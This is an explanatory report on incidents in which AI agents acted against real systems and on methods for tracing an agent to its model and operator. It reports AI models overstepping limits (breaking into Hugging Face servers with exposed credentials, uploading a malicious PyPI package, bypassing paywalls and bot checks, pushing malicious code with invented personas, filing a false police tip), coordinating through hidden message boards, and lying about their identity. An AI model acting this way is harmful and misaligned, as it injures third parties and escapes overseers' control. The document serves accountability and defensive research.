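Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, later identified one of the states involved as Georgia. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, the data were aggregate vote counts from a dashboard that normally charges for access. The state websites on Transluce's list belonged to California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, so the Georgia case doesn't match any of them. The sites that Anthropic left unnamed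 could still overlap with the list.

### Unknown operators and named models

Volunteers working with Transluce published three more investigations in October, and two of them name no suspect. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both as "Model and operator unknown". One describes searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery.net. The other describes two attempts to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, by analysing a recording of the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One of those attempts split its code across 42 web addresses.

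Both cases resemble the activity from the spring, and a less careful investigator might have added them to OpenAI's total. Leaving them unattributed does little practical harm, because an archive can still block the requests, and somebody can add a name if a company comes forward or a log turns up. A mistaken attribution would be harder to correct and would give the real operator less reason to come forward.

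The third investigation does identify the models as MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. During benchmark runs, they tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency, although Transluce lists no confirmed success. The developers are therefore known to be the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes GLM, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

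The model names do not identify the operator. Anyone can run a public benchmark, and MiniMax and Z.ai have both released open-weight models, which a tester can run without an account at either company. The mixture of models suggests that somebody was comparing them, possibly an independent evaluator or a developer measuring its own model against competitors' models.

When models from three developers try to get around the same agency's checks, the cause may be something they had in common, such as the benchmark task or the scaffold. If so, the operator, who chose the task and connected the models to the live web, would be better able to prevent a repeat than any one developer.

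## What do developers' own disclosures settle?

A developer can search its own records for an agent's actions, which outsiders studying a wiki or a web archive cannot do. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack on its servers and could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified whose they were while investigating something else.

### Two investigations of one attack

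Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers. From there, the attacker collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought it could have been either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without any.

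Neither was right. The agents were running on OpenAI's own models, in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

The attack traffic did not lead back to OpenAI because the agents had worked through other people's accounts and machines. According to OpenAI's technical report, they logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They relayed requests through a customer's program on the cloud service Modal and through public tools such as a website screenshot service. They controlled the servers they had captured by posting commands in a public Hugging Face dataset that the servers checked every five seconds.

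| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its servers | |
| 16 July | Announces the attack, model unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about agents in its own research systems |
| 20 July | Says it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |
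| 21 July | | Announces that its models carried out the attack |

The agents had stored the credentials in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI realised it was investigating the same incident as Hugging Face when Hugging Face replied about the credentials.

The match alone was not conclusive, because some of the credentials the agents used had been public and a second intruder could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the match made a single incident possible. But Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server. An unrelated attacker is very unlikely to have left all three traces.

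Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue pointing to OpenAI before OpenAI called. The hostname would have been hard to interpret, because an internal server's name may not include the company's name, and a hostname among an attacker's files could belong to another victim. OpenAI's records were much more specific. They included the agents' written reasoning, in which one agent noted that it had run a command on a Hugging Face server at 17:24:54. That note links a particular agent to a particular action, and Hugging Face could check the time against its own log.

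### What OpenAI added later

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it already sold, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, replied that his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police.

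Three days after the announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing pressure on the company to disclose more. OpenAI responded on 28 July with seven bullet points, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted with Hugging Face's much fuller account.

One bullet point corrected the description of the second model, which was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Nobody outside the company had access to it, so no outsider could have identified it by comparing its behaviour with that of known models. Another bullet point disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

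The technical report of 26 August distinguished what each of the two models did. The prototype led the attack. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated a technique to run code on a different server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Both models used the same hidden message board and some of the same methods, so Hugging Face would have struggled to tell from its side which model had done what.

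The report also showed what OpenAI's first account had left out. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The alert behind that statement came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement, and it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network scanning to the same hacking test and advised that the test could continue.

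OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The signals matter for responsibility, because a company that saw such behaviour in May was better able to foresee harm in July. They do not affect the identification of OpenAI's models.

### A shared test environment

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three cases. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, a contractor that measures how well models can hack. Claude had to find a secret "flag" in a simulated network and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were online.

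In the first case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. They learned of the incident and its source at the same time, whereas investigators usually start with an incident and look for the agent behind it.

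Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, according to OpenAI's account (2026), published on 4 August. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Meta confirmed a case of its own that week.

The companies mostly blamed the test. OpenAI said the testing environment was misconfigured, and Irregular described the incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Anthropic attributed the internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends.

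The facts support part of this explanation. Models from three developers reached real systems from one contractor's environment, which none could have done if it had been sealed. But Anthropic was also partly responsible. Its instructions to Claude set no limits on where to look for the flag, and it acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connection before the tests and watched the logs during them.

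The open connection also doesn't explain what the models did once they were online. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. On 9 September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic revised its explanation and identified two forms of misalignment: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had pursued their task recklessly.

Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI incident and edited what it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

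Other parts of the July account changed too:

- Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. When it restarted that model, the model continued the attack in most cases.
- Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked. In July, Anthropic had mentioned only that the model extracted credentials and gained access to a database.
- There was a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

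The office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, so even a developer with complete records can undercount its own incidents. The company said it had limited its preliminary analysis in order to disclose quickly.

Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of why the models in the first three incidents behaved as they did, but not which models it named. This would be expected if Anthropic could read a model's name from a record but had to infer why the model acted as it did. An early disclosure can therefore reliably identify the model and still be wrong about fault.

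Irregular has disclosed less than its customers have. When Martin asked whether the problem had affected other clients, a spokesperson said the company could not go into further details. A fourth developer's model may also have attacked somebody from the same environment. Irregular also stressed that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", which Martin contrasts with the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went on PyPI. Both descriptions can be true, because Mythos 5 was extremely persistent but used basic techniques.

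### The UK institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models for hacking ability, and in late July it caught some of them acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

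AISI had the transcripts, so it could name the models without relying on Anthropic or OpenAI. It attributed 17 actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider looking only at the project on GitHub would have found this harder. According to OpenAI, its model reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. An investigator who traced the token to its account could easily have blamed one model for the other's action.

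AISI said its own choices were among the causes. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had little to gain from inventing these mistakes, so its account is more credible on this point than a company's claim that its contractor was at fault.

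The developers emphasised the same conditions. OpenAI pointed to the missing instruction about internet use, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Both statements are accurate. But AISI found that the conditions did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

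The models also differed in how often they overstepped. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. Weaker models also may not have got far enough to try. Even so, a faulty test would not by itself explain why one model accounted for nearly all the misconduct.

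### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's report of 9 October went beyond hacking tests to other evaluations and the company's internal use of Claude. Besides the workarounds for paid data and page-fetching limits, it disclosed that Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic described the cases' impact as minimal. It said it withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

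One of the organisations identified itself. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that an Anthropic model submitted false information about an unsolved murder through a police website. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) by the American network ABC News.

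Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites local reporting that the tip had arrived on 18 July, 81 days earlier, and a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. If those reports are right, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, and it informed the police less than three weeks after discovering it. Anthropic published its own report two days later.

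The police had little chance of working this out themselves. A few sentences in a web form give little evidence of who wrote them, and a detective who found that the tip was false would probably have assumed that a person had lied.

The case also shows why a company's assurances need careful reading. Anthropic reported in September that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity" to the four hacking incidents. That statement can be true even if the search covered the false tip, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported on 5 December that Anthropic's tests had also produced 20 visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody had processed any of them when they came to light.

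### OpenAI's silence about the wiki

On 26 August, OpenAI published its own long account of agents communicating without permission, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It explains that agents often left notes in external systems, where other agents found them and started to collaborate. OpenAI illustrated this with a made-up web address that it called "highly representative" of what it had seen. The account did not mention DSE wiki, where OpenAI's agents had been doing much the same thing in public for weeks.

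OpenAI acknowledged those agents ten days later, after the researchers' report had appeared. By then, its officials had known about them for weeks. If the visits from OpenAI's network in late June were its staff finding the wiki, they had known for about ten weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI also committed to setting rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

The delay may have had reasons other than concealment. OpenAI was still reviewing many incidents, and posting on a neglected wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. In its 28 July update, OpenAI had ruled out only other activity of the same "severity or scale" as the Hugging Face attack. But the wiki's moderator, who had spent June deleting the agents' pages, could have used the information at the time. With earlier disclosure, the public would also have known in August that the problem extended beyond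 hacking tests.

A company's admission is much better evidence than its silence. A developer has little reason to admit to an attack by somebody else's agents, although it might welcome publicity about how capable its models are. OpenAI did describe the Hugging Face incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But Hugging Face's evidence matched OpenAI's, which makes it implausible that OpenAI invented its admission.

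A developer's silence about an incident is stronger evidence in its favour if it usually discloses its agents' incidents. Suppose a developer publicly admits 30% of them within three months. If its agents were responsible for an incident, there is a 70% chance that it will have said nothing by then, and if they were not, it will almost certainly have said nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.7, so an investigator who started at 50% should still put the probability that its agents were responsible at about 41%. If the developer admitted 90% of incidents, the same silence would reduce the probability to about 9%. Outsiders have no good way to estimate what share of incidents a developer admits, because they don't know how many have never come to light.

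## Can an agent's behaviour reveal which model runs it?

When no company admits to an incident, outsiders have only what the agent wrote and did. Researchers can often identify the model from this evidence. The best laboratory tests are right about 99% of the time, but accuracy can fall to chance when an agent uses a scaffold the researchers did not prepare for.

In a technique called fingerprinting, researchers run known models many times, record how each one behaves, and compare the unknown agent with those records. In closed-set identification, they assume that the agent runs one of the models on their list and pick the closest match. In open-set identification, they can also conclude that it runs none of them. Most of the impressive results are for closed-set identification, but investigators nearly always face the open-set problem, because new models come out constantly and some are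 never released.

### Why models behave differently

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text according to probabilities it learned in training. Developers use different training material and reward different behaviour, so their models acquire different habits, including many that nobody intended. For example, *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, 20 times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always picked red, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always picked blue.

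Models also differ in their wording. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier classifier that could tell the models of five companies apart with 97% accuracy from their replies alone, and word choice was a strong signal.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify models by another habit, which tools they call. The theory is that training for agent work builds these choices into a model's parameters. *AgentProv* treats wording as unreliable because a provider's hidden instructions can change it enough to make text-based tests wrongly indicate that an honest provider has secretly swapped models.

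Asking an agent which model it runs on is unreliable, as the false claims to be ChatGPT suggested. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 current models ten times each, only 8% of the answers named the exact model. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was GPT-5 all ten times.

### Ordinary conversation

LLMmap, a test from 2025, could distinguish 42 models by their answers to eight prepared queries. A person watching the agent might notice such queries, so *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests whether ordinary conversation can also distinguish models. The researchers combined six models with 40 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Another model chatted with these agents about 70 topics, such as customer support and negotiation, producing 240,000 transcripts.

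Their program turns each transcript into a list of numbers. Some are counts of words and short runs of letters, with more weight on those that are rare in other transcripts. Others measure punctuation and message length. A ridge classifier, a simple statistical method, learns how strongly each number points to each model, adds up the evidence and picks the model with the highest total. It was right 98% of the time, and 95% of the time when separating two sizes of the same model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

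Random guessing among the six candidates would be right 17% of the time, and the agent was always running one of them. Identifying the system prompt was harder. The classifier needed about 1,000 labelled conversations for every combination of model and prompt, and operators change their prompts too often for anyone to collect that many.

White and colleagues therefore built a second test, which assesses whether two conversations came from the same agent. A neural network takes both conversations as input and gives the pair a score. It needs no earlier examples of either agent. In the main experiment, both agents in every pair ran the same model, so the network had to detect a difference in their instructions.

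The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random pair of conversations from the same agent than to a random pair from different agents. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The network reached 0.77 with one conversation per agent and 0.94 with 50.

The number of false matches an investigator should expect depends on how high a score counts as a match, so it can't be worked out from an AUC of 0.94 alone. White and colleagues give two sets of thresholds that do not agree. With 50 conversations per agent, one set catches 76% of the matching pairs and wrongly matches 7% of the others, while the other catches 90% and wrongly matches 1%.

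The pairwise test also worked outside the laboratory. On the customer-service assistants of five airlines, with company names and flight details disguised, it reached an AUC of 0.87 from single excerpts and 0.93 from 50 combined. On conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, it scored 0.96, which fell to 0.81 when the researchers removed messages that a scammer had repeated. The researchers could not check the 98% result in the same way, because neither the airlines nor the suspected scammers disclose which model they use.

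An operator who wants to avoid recognition can have a second model rewrite everything the agent says. Rewriting reduced the AUC of the pairwise test by 0.10, but using ten conversations per agent raised it back to 0.94. The researchers did not report how well the 98% classifier works after rewriting, but its performance would probably fall more because it relies on words and punctuation.

The pairwise question may be more useful for an investigation like Transluce's, because answering it could link activity on two sites before anyone has a suspect. But a match would not identify a company. Agents that read and imitate each other's posts, as some on DSE wiki may have done, could also look more alike than they are.

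### Multiple-choice questions

Yan and colleagues use the kind of preference that showed up in the rainbow question. When an agent visits a website, the site shows it a few multiple-choice questions instead of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The questions have no right answers, and the agent's choices reveal its model.

It is hard to find questions that different models answer differently. When the researchers asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models in one trial chose the lion. When they asked the models to "choose one African animal", GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose the elephant, Gemini-3.7-Flash usually chose the zebra, and Kimi-K2.6 still chose the lion.

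To find such questions automatically, they generated 275 candidates and had seven models suggest answers to each. A question scored 0 if all seven models gave the same answers, and higher the less their answers overlapped. They kept the 30 highest-scoring questions for the next stage.

In one test of four models, another model removed answers one round at a time to make the remaining choices more revealing. For example, in a question about tokens for a board game, all four chose the "meeple", a small wooden figure. Without that option, they split between a knight, a thimble, a cone and a car.

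The researchers then put each question to every model about 50 times and estimated how likely the model was to give each answer:

estimated probability = (times the model gave the answer + 1) ÷ (times asked + number of answers offered)

Adding 1 to each count ensures that no answer has a probability of zero, so a single unusual choice can't rule a model out. If a rainbow question has seven possible answers and each model is tested 20 times, a model that always chose blue gets a probability of 21/27 for blue, or 78%, and a model that always chose red gets 1/27, or 4%. If a visiting agent then chooses blue, the likelihood ratio is 21 in favour of the first model. The method treats the agent's answers as independent, multiplies their probabilities, and picks the model under which the whole set is most probable.

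The method identified the right model out of 25 in 91.7% of trials with five questions and 99.0% with ten. Closely related models were the hardest to identify. After ten questions, the method still mistook Grok-4.5 for Grok-4.6 in 6% of trials, and it took 21 questions to identify every model correctly at least 99% of the time.

Those tests queried the models directly. The researchers also ran seven models in each of four popular scaffolds, asking every agent to fetch a weather report from a site that used the questions. Accuracy over the 28 combinations was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after 30, though the method now had only seven models to choose from. The scaffold affected accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 running in OpenClaw was identified only 67% of the time from ten answers, but 96.5% of the time from 30. OpenClaw warns its model that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed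 the model's choices.

Yan and colleagues present this method as an attack by the website. A site that knows which model is visiting can choose a prompt injection (text that tricks an agent into following somebody else's instructions) to suit that model's weaknesses. None of the agents in their test refused the questions or warned its user. Operators have good reason to change this behaviour. If an agent refused or answered at random, the method would fail for a forum owner like Ines as well as for an attacker.

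### Errors and repairs

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) consider a customer who pays for an agent running on a particular model but suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper one. The customer can give the agent tasks and see its tool calls, but cannot see which model it runs on.

One method gives the agent a string of characters that is awkward to copy, such as an ID number with an invisible character inside it, and tells it to pass the string to a tool exactly as written. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and different model families divide the same string differently, so some are more likely to garble it. The tool accepts only correctly formatted input, so a garbled string produces an error message, and the agent tries again.

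The record of one such attempt is a trace, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂) and so on, where each a is what the agent sent to the tool and each o is either success or a type of error. The task is closed-set identification, which means working out which model on a fixed list of candidates produced a given set of traces.

The first error helps to separate model families, but it can't separate two models that divide text in the same way. Their repairs can. After the same initial error, Llama-3-8B often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often rewrote the offending character in a form the tool accepted. The researchers describe these sequences with a Markov chain, in which the probability of each repair depends on the one before it:

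P(trace | model) = P(first outcome) × P(first repair | first outcome) × P(second repair | first repair, first outcome) × …

They estimate these probabilities for each model from 50 strings and test the method on 50 others. They attribute the observed traces to the model that makes them most probable, after an adjustment that stops long traces from counting too much.

Among six models, the method was right 96.0% of the time with 50 strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. Accuracy fell to 77.0% when the researchers counted each kind of repair but ignored their order, and to 66.8% when they used only the first outcome. Five of the six models had instructions to pose as the sixth, GPT-4o, so a classifier based on writing style was right less than 30% of the time.

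All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may copy awkward strings more reliably, leaving fewer errors to study. The method also works only if the scaffold stays the same throughout and error messages reach the model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal could be lost if software cleans up the model's output before it reaches the tool.

Outsiders sometimes see a sequence of repairs, as in the requests for Thai drug statistics on urlquery.net. An investigator could run candidate models against the same obstacle and compare their next moves, but would have to guess the scaffold, which AgentTrace holds constant.

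### A change of scaffold

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scaffold matters. In the study, 14 models researched questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a small script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses between them. A site owner could collect this evidence without the agent noticing.

The results are F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. The headline figure of 96% is for one easily recognised model on one task. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing.

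The agents' pauses were the most informative clues, so adding random delays made the classifier less accurate. It regained most of its accuracy after the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions, because it could use other clues, such as where an agent clicked. The researchers did not vary the location of the servers that ran the models, which could also change the timing of the agents' actions.

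In a test with six models, the classifier scored about 80% when it had trained on sessions from the same scaffold, but between 10% and 21% when it had trained on a different one. Guessing would give about 17%. Training on both scaffolds restored most of the accuracy. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or trained on Amazon and tested on Wikipedia, scored below 30%. Ines would therefore need recordings of many models on her own forum, in the scaffolds her visitors use. She would also need long visits, because the average score was 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after 100.

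Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, found that LLMmap, which is accurate on direct answers, identified only 45% to 57% of models inside coding agents. Their method gives an agent small programming jobs with complications. In one, the instructions require lower-case text, but a test supplied with the program requires the original capitals. The method records how the agent handles the conflict, whether it checks its edits and how it recovers from temporary failures. It identified 24 recent models with 91% to 99% accuracy, but the researchers had to prepare separate references for each of the three scaffolds.

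### Models that are not on the list

A closed-set test always picks a model from a fixed list. If the list contains 25 models and the agent runs a 26th, the test will pick one of the 25, and each extra answer from the agent may make the wrong match look more certain.

To prevent this, researchers set a minimum match quality, below which the test returns "unknown". They check the result by deliberately leaving some models off the list.

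| Test | Listed models it named correctly | Unlisted models it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (Yan and colleagues; 20 models listed, 5 not) | 95% | 90% |
| Coding jobs (Wang and colleagues; 16 listed, 4 not) | 71–76% | 85–88% |
| LLMmap, on the same coding agents | 46–56% | 0–10% |

The comparison puts LLMmap at a disadvantage because its detector, unlike the coding test's, was not trained with unlisted models. The coding test's task was also difficult, because every unlisted model came from the same family as a listed one.

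A stricter threshold rejects more unlisted models but also more listed ones. With a looser threshold, Yan and colleagues' test correctly named 99% of the listed models but rejected only 80% of the unlisted ones. Even with the settings in the table, about one in ten of the names the test gave would be wrong if half of the agents visiting a site ran unlisted models.

A model that is easy to identify when it is on the list of known models can be hard to recognise as unknown when it is left off. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models for Lugoloobi and colleagues to identify, but when they left it off the list, their classifier did worse than chance at telling it from the known models on three of four tasks.

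The correct answer for the internal prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face would have been "unknown". A closed-set test, which always picks from a fixed list of models, would have named some other model, perhaps another company's.

### No chance to ask questions

Ines found the posts the morning after the agent left, so she could not test it with questions or an awkward string. Some site owners who expect trouble plant a canary, a distinctive signal meant to turn up later in a hosting provider's logs. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy servers that get an agent to reveal, during its attack, which model runs it.

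One decoy offers passwords and keys for electrical substations. To get them, the agent must fill in the paperwork a real company might require, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The defender sees only what reaches the server, not the agent's instructions or reasoning. A program compares the agent's text with samples from 15 models, using sequences of two to five letters.

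This experiment is closer to a real incident than the others, and its results are weaker. The program identified the right model from the writing alone in 36% to 54% of attacks, depending on the decoy and on whether it had been given examples of the same kind of attack and the same scaffold. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

Combined accuracy was 90% to 92%, but most of it came from agents stating which model they ran on. The decoys refuse a connection unless the agent states its model, and they reject names that agents often make up or borrow. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried the names of six retired models before it gave its own. The program accepts the first plausible name, and that name alone was correct in 84% to 90% of attacks. Agents were more truthful here than when asked directly, perhaps because the request looked like a technical setting they had to get right.

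An agent can easily be made to lie about which model runs it. In a further experiment, Pasquini and colleagues instructed agents to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The right model could still be identified from the agent's writing in 77% of the runs in which it lied. That is much better than in the main experiment, but this one involved only six models and one kind of attack.

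A decoy can also identify the scaffold, which would help a defender choose the right references. One decoy leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the agent's software gives up. It also leaks passwords in several formats, because some scaffolds hide part of a password before the model sees it. Pasquini and colleagues used clues like these to choose among four scaffolds, and they were right in 92% of runs.

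They have since put some decoys on the internet and recorded a few real attacks. In one attack, they identified the agent as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own scaffold. They had tested neither that model nor that scaffold, so they presumably relied on what the agent said about itself, which an attacker could have told it to say.

Ines still has the posts, so she could give several models the employee's request and compare their wording with the posts. For a fair comparison, she would need the shop's scaffold and its standing instructions, and if she had those, she would probably know whose agent it was.

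### How often a positive result is right

Even a very accurate test's positive results can be mostly wrong if the model it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 in 200 of the agents that visit a site runs model X, and a test correctly flags 99% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 20,000 visiting agents, 100 run X and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 199 of the other 19,900. Only 99 of the 298 flagged agents run X, so a positive result is right about 33% of the time.

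The formula for updating odds gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 199 and the likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99, so the posterior odds are 99 to 199. If other evidence had narrowed the candidates to ten equally likely models, the same positive result would make X about 92% likely. Fingerprinting is therefore much more useful for checking a suspicion than for searching all the traffic to a website.

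A second positive result would raise the probability from 33% to 98% only if it were independent of the first, and often it won't be. If the test flagged an agent because its model happens to write like X, it will probably flag the same agent again. The 1% error rate is also an average over the models the researchers tested, and it could be far higher for a model that closely resembles X, perhaps because somebody made it from X.

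## Why are open-weight and fine-tuned models harder to attribute?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, it can no longer control who runs the model or how they modify it. An investigator may identify the model correctly and still know almost nothing about who ran the agent. Someone may also have trained the model further since its release, perhaps to imitate another company's model.

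### No company to ask

Only Anthropic and the cloud companies it works with can run Claude. An investigator who recognises Claude therefore knows the few companies that may have the operator's account and a log of what the model read and wrote.

Recognising an open-weight model gives no such lead, because an operator can run it on its own machines. If the garden-supply shop had run its agent on a computer in the back office, the only log of the session would have been there, and the shop could have deleted it. If the shop had rented a bare machine from a cloud company, that company would know who paid but would normally have no record of the model's input and output.

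Investigators could once learn something about an operator from the skill of a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), this clue is no longer reliable. A hacktivist, individual criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked several victims in ways that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Open weights do help investigators in one way, because anyone can run the same model again and watch what it does.

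### Fine-tuned models that still resemble the original

Fine-tuning often leaves a model's incidental habits in place. In *AgentProv*, Wang and colleagues recorded which tools 36 small models chose in 20 situations and measured how much their choices differed. Models from the same family usually made similar choices. The exception was Hermes, a series that Nous Research makes by training other companies' models to chat in a particular style. The Hermes models in the test were made from two Llama models and one Mistral model, and each one's choices were closer to those of the model it was made from than to those of the other Hermes models.

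A fingerprint based on tool choices would therefore trace a Hermes agent to Meta or Mistral, even if its harmful behaviour came from Nous Research's training. The wording of the posts on Ines's forum could mislead her in the same way.

Other kinds of training change the fingerprint much more. One Qwen3 model that Alibaba trained to reason at length was about 14 times as far from the other four Qwen3 models as they were from each other. An investigator looking for typical Qwen3 habits could have failed to recognize it as a Qwen3 model.

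The result also depends on whether a test looks for an exact match or a related model. Wang and colleagues' test correctly reported a difference for all 630 pairs of distinct models, including closely related ones. A test for an exact match can therefore correctly report that a model is not the one Meta released, even if somebody made it from Meta's model.

### Models that imitate Claude

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can make two companies' models behave alike even though neither company has used the other's weights. Developers commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026 it became the subject of a dispute between Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

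In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had collected nearly 29 million more through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven laboratories, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that one Alibaba operation alone accounted for 151 million exchanges.

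Anthropic based the February accusations on IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, rather than on a resemblance between the models. The company says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

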